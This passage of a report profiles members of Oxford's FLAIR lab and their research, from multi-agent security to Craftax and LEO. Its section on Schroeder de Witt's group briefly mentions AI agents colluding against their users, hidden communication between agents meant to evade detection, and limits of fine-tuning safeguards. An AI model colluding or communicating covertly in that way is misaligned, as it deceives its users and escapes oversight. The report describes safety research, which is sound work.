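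His support comes at least partly from fellowships, which usually run for a fixed term. He holds one from the Royal Academy of Engineering and an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt. His undated university profile also lists him as an "incoming" Open Fellow of EPSRC, the public funding body for engineering and physical sciences, so that fellowship had not started when the university last updated the page. He has raised more than £3.5 million as sole principal investigator. The profile doesn't include the date he founded OWL, which was not one of the five groups that merged into BOLD in June 2026.

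The group's main subject is multi-agent security, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. A developer can test one agent thoroughly and still learn little about how it will behave among others, which may manipulate it or cooperate with it against their users' interests. In the profile, Schroeder de Witt's own lab says he recently "defined" this field, but other researchers had studied related problems under other names, including opponent shaping.

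OWL aims to produce what it calls technical assurance, meaning evidence, which outsiders can check, that an AI system will stay within stated limits even under attack. Some of its theoretical work is on hidden communication between AI agents and on attacks that are difficult or impossible to detect. The group, which lists debate among its tools, also designs tests for multi-agent systems, develops ways to spot unusual behaviour, and measures how well other people's safety tools work.

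The programme has become broad. *Oxford Witt Lab Projects*, a University of Oxford page for prospective students, offers projects on AI agents for cyber attack and defence, undetectable threats, the limits of interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and the evaluation of groups of agents. Its reading list includes a paper from December 2025, so the page is at least that recent.

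The group's own papers on the list include MALT (2025), which trains several language models to work together on reasoning problems, and REAL (2025), a set of simulated websites for testing AI agents. Schroeder de Witt also wrote the 2025 survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which includes a case study of how M-FOS, a method he helped invent, could serve as an attack.

### Alexandra Souly and the AI Security Institute

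Another paper on OWL's list, presented at NeurIPS 2025, examines the limits of some safeguards on services that let customers fine-tune language models. Its authors include Schroeder de Witt, Souly and Robert Kirk. Kirk did a PhD in DARK from 2020 to 2025 and then became a research scientist at the AI Security Institute.

Souly's tie to FLAIR is weaker than Khan's or Schroeder de Witt's. She took her master's degree at UCL as part of DARK and co-authored JaxMARL, though not as a core contributor. According to MATS's profile *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, she had earlier studied mathematics at Cambridge, and she has also worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and interned at CHAI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley.

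The undated profile lists her as a member of the institute's Red Team, which attacks systems as an adversary would to find their weaknesses. She has tested leading companies' models before release, including their safeguards against misuse, and helped build StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, two public tests of whether models comply with harmful requests.

Souly's profile and DARK's list don't include the date she joined the institute. She probably joined before February 2025, when the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", because DARK uses the old name for her employer and the new one for Kirk's.

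## Later and co-supervised students: Ellis, Jackson, Rutherford, Matthews, Beukman and others, up to December 2026

Many of FLAIR's later students had a second supervisor in another group. Benjamin Ellis, one of the five best known, left Oxford in 2025. The other four, Matthew Jackson, Alexander Rutherford, Michael Matthews and Michael Beukman, are still there according to the latest public records. All five worked on training environments and on how to stop agents from doing well in them by memorising a routine.

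### Benjamin Ellis and SMACv2

Ellis studied computer science at Cambridge until 2018, then spent two years as a software engineer on the core trading technology team at Man AHL, an investment manager. Ellis began a DPhil through the AIMS CDT in 2020, a year before Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department, so Foerster must have become co-supervisor, alongside Shimon Whiteson, after the doctorate had started.

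Ellis's own page dates the degree 2020 to 2024, but Ellis wrote the page as a fourth-year student, so 2024 was the planned end date. The Oxford computer science department's page, *Benjamin Ellis*, gives a leaving date of 11 April 2025. It names only Whiteson as supervisor, so it doesn't show Ellis's link to FLAIR. A search in December 2026 found no record of a thesis or a later job.

Ellis's best-known paper is *SMACv2*, which revises the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a 2019 benchmark. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a small battle and sees only what is near it. Winning was supposed to require agents to react to what they saw and to coordinate. To test this, Ellis and colleagues trained agents that received little more than the number of steps since the battle began. On many maps, these agents still won a fair share of battles.

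They could do so because each battle started in much the same way, so a fixed sequence of moves often worked. SMACv2 varies the unit types and starting positions between battles, which makes a memorised sequence far less useful. Most MARL papers rely on one or two environments, so a flaw in a popular one can skew the results of many of them.

### Alexander Rutherford and the choice of training levels

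Foerster co-supervises Rutherford with Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda of the Oxford Robotics Institute. Undated pages on Rutherford's website and the institute's site describe Rutherford as a PhD student. Rutherford's website also mentions a post as college lecturer in engineering at Pembroke College, Oxford, but college lectureships are often part-time teaching jobs, so the post doesn't mean that the doctorate had ended.

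Varying the levels, as SMACv2 does, means choosing which ones to use. An agent learns little from a level it always wins or one it can't win. In unsupervised environment design, a program picks the levels and favours those with high "regret", the gap between the best possible score and the agent's current score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so these programs use an estimate.

Rutherford was first author of *No Regrets* (2024), which examined those estimates. They turned out to follow the agent's success rate more closely than its regret, and agents were spending much of their practice on levels they had already mastered. The paper's alternative is simpler. The agent plays each candidate level several times, its success rate is p, and the level's score is p(1 − p):

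| Success rate p | Score p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

A level the agent wins half the time therefore scores nearly three times as high as one it wins 90% of the time. Agents trained on the highest-scoring levels did better than those trained with the existing methods, in both simple mazes and a simulated robot navigation task.

The formula works only for tasks with a clear success or failure, which many tasks don't have. It also gives a score of zero both to an impossible level and to one the agent is about to solve. Measuring p takes a lot of extra play, which is practical mainly because environments written in JAX run so fast.

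### Matthew Jackson, from learned algorithms to generated experience

Jackson took a first degree in computer science at Cambridge and a master's in machine learning at UCL, where UCL DARK Lab lists Jackson as a 2021 student. Jackson then went to Oxford for a doctorate through the AIMS CDT, supervised by Whiteson and Foerster. WhiRL's undated profile mentions work on question answering at Amazon Alexa, efficient neural networks at Arm, and computer vision at a security start-up, but lists no later job. Jackson still gave Oxford as an affiliation on a paper from May 2026.

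Matthew Thomas Jackson's papers, listed up to November 2025 in the bibliography database dblp, fall roughly into two periods. Until 2024 he mainly studied how computers can discover learning algorithms, the field Lu had worked in. A learning rule found by search may fail on tasks unlike those used in the search. Jackson's 2023 paper with Minqi Jiang, Lu and others, *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, addressed this by choosing the tasks automatically too. Rutherford later criticised this general approach and tried to improve it.

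The later papers focus more on where an agent's experience comes from. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024), with Matthews, Ellis and Cong Lu among the co-authors, uses a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to produce artificial records of an agent acting. This helps when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recordings because practice would be slow or dangerous. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), with Tim Rocktäschel and Jack Parker-Holder of DARK, returns to choosing levels, but inside a simulation that a neural network has learned.

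### Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and Craftax

Matthews was also a master's student in DARK, supervised by Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, and then spent nearly two years at the London company VivaCity, applying RL to traffic control. According to Matthews's CV, the DPhil began in October 2023 under Foerster and is expected to end in April 2027. The CV also lists an internship at Meta's FAIR lab in New York from June to December 2025, under Mikael Henaff.

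Beukman came from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. A web page describes Beukman as a third-year student of Foerster who has "just finished" a student researcher post with Clare Lyle at Google DeepMind. The page is undated and gives no dates for the post, but Beukman was already publishing from Oxford in February 2024, so the third year probably ended by autumn 2026.

The two students' best-known joint project is the game *Craftax*. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argued that existing environments for open-ended learning were either too slow for a university lab or too simple to be interesting. One of the slow ones was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and researchers normally allow an agent only a million steps of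 play.

The team first rewrote Crafter in JAX as Craftax-Classic, which runs 257 times faster on the same machine. At that speed, PPO trained for a billion steps in 51 minutes on one chip and reached about 90% of the maximum reward.

So they built a harder game, the full Craftax, which has nine floors, 19 kinds of creature, spells, armour and a final battle, and still runs 169 times faster than Crafter. Each floor needs different tactics. Potion effects change from one game to the next, so an agent must experiment to learn which colour heals and which harms. The 65 achievements are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on difficulty. In early tests each was worth one point, and agents that went down to the dungeons died quickly and learned to avoid them.

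Matthews, Beukman and colleagues report in *The Craftax Benchmark* that no agent reached any achievement in the game's two hardest classes during the standard test of a billion steps. At human speed, that many steps would take more than six years of continuous play. The agents included some with a memory and some that earned extra reward for exploring unfamiliar parts of the game. One of the game's designers completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of play, with unlimited time to think before each move.

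Matthews and Beukman were next joint first authors on *Kinetix*, with Chris Lu and Foerster as co-authors. ICLR 2025 selected it for an oral presentation, as it did 1.8% of submissions. Kinetix can generate tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. An agent trained on random puzzles could solve some hand-designed ones it had never seen. After further training on a hard puzzle, it also did better than an agent trained from scratch.

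### How far agents have got in Craftax

The full Craftax game was still unsolved two years after its release. *CODE-SHARP*, a February 2026 paper on agents that build up a library of skills, tests its agents only on the first four levels because, as far as its authors knew, no algorithm trained on Craftax had gone deeper.

Agents now routinely reach the dungeon. In March 2026, *SCALAR* reported that most of its comparison methods did so in 80–95% of runs. This is a modest achievement, because the surface level is small enough for an agent to find the staircase by chance before it dies. The same methods collected a diamond in only 35–40% of Craftax-Classic runs, although every map contains at least one. The Classic map is larger, and finding a diamond takes a longer and better-directed search.

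Scores on Craftax-Classic look much better, but they depend heavily on how long the agent trains. In 2025, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reported 69.66% of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 65% for human players and 53.2% for DreamerV3, an earlier method. Ordinary PPO had reached 90% in 2024, but with a billion steps. The 2025 result therefore shows progress in learning from few steps and has little bearing on the full game.

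A search in December 2026 found no newer overall score for the full game. All these results come from agents trained on Craftax itself, so they don't show how well a general-purpose model from late 2026 would play it.

### Learning about every goal at once

Matthews, Jackson and Beukman returned to the full game in a paper for ICML 2026. They started from the problem that an agent practising one goal usually learns only about that goal, wasting most of what it sees, and learns very little if it fails. By contrast, a person who passes the dentist on the way to the supermarket will find the dentist more easily next time.

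One remedy is to replay the recording as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. The usual version, hindsight experience replay, substitutes a goal that the agent happened to achieve later in the episode. In principle, the agent could repeat this for every goal, but the work grows with the number of goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 goals for Craftax, from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe, so going through them one by one would multiply the work by 512.

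Their method, LEO, uses a network that takes in only the situation and estimates the value of every possible action for every goal. A standard network also takes in one goal and estimates the value of each action for that goal alone. With 43 actions and 512 goals, LEO's network produces about 22,000 estimates in a single pass. Training was 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than going through all the goals separately.

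LEO did better than the earlier methods on the full game, particularly on hard goals. It was often worse on easy ones, probably because the network has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals even though only one matters at a time. The team therefore trained a standard network alongside it and used LEO as a teacher.

For example, the standard network never learned to collect coal on its own. In the combined system, LEO learned to do it early but poorly. Some of LEO's attempts succeeded, and the standard network learned from those and became much better at it than LEO.

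The combination had by far the highest average success rate on the full game, but it was only slightly ahead of plain PPO on Craftax-Classic, which has 136 mostly easier goals. In two simulated mazes for a four-legged robot, LEO clearly outperformed existing methods in the smaller one and roughly tied with them in the larger. LEO needs a fixed list of goals short enough to fit in the network's output, so it wouldn't suit an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language.

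The project may have grown partly out of Matthews's internship at Meta, which also dealt with goals and hard exploration. Scott Fujimoto, a co-author of the LEO paper, wrote a paper with Matthews and Henaff during that internship. But Matthews lists only an Oxford affiliation on the LEO paper.

### Other students, and who was there at the merger

UCL DARK Lab lists Jonathan Cook and Sam Coward, the two students it shared with Foerster, as starting in 2022 and gives no end date for either. The Craftax project page, however, lists Coward only under FLAIR. Cook took a master's at UCL before starting the doctorate at Oxford.

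Foerster and Whiteson co-supervise Bidipta Sarkar, who came to Oxford after finishing a computer science degree at Stanford in 2024. According to WhiRL's profile, Sarkar researches agents that can cooperate after training separately, one of Foerster's original interests. Francesco Capuano arrived in 2025, after working at companies including Hugging Face and Mistral AI. Capuano's page on the Oxford Robotics Institute website lists Foerster and the roboticist Ingmar Posner as joint supervisors.

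Alexander Goldie was first author of a 2024 paper with Lu, Jackson, Whiteson and Foerster on whether learned optimisers, which adjust a network's weights by a rule found through training, make RL easier. A search in December 2026 found no page giving Goldie's current position. Andrei Lupu's page on The Org, a staff directory, gives an expected graduation date of 2026 and mentions time at Meta. It dates that time from November 2022 to September 2020, which is impossible, so its other dates need checking too.

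Silvia Sapora is on the alumni list of Yee Whye Teh, a professor in Oxford's statistics department. The University of Oxford page lists Sapora as now at Apple, "exact title unclear", and mentions no co-supervisor, though it names Foerster as co-supervisor of Anya Sims, a current student of Teh's. The page includes a student due to join in October 2026, so it was evidently updated that year.

The same page has the only link to Recursive, the AI company Rocktäschel co-founded. Cong Lu, who shared first authorship of The AI Scientist with Chris Lu, did a DPhil with Teh and is now on Recursive's founding team. Cong Lu wrote papers with several FLAIR students but, on this evidence, belonged to Teh's group. The public profiles of FLAIR's own students described here don't mention Recursive.

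The universities did not publish a list of who was in FLAIR when it became part of BOLD in June 2026. The best evidence is the LEO paper from a month earlier, which lists Oxford as the affiliation of Matthews, Jackson, Beukman, Thomas Foster and Alistair Letcher, though this doesn't prove that each of them was in the lab. Matthews, whose degree was due to finish in April 2027, was almost certainly still a student, and so were Capuano and Sarkar, who had started only one or two years before.
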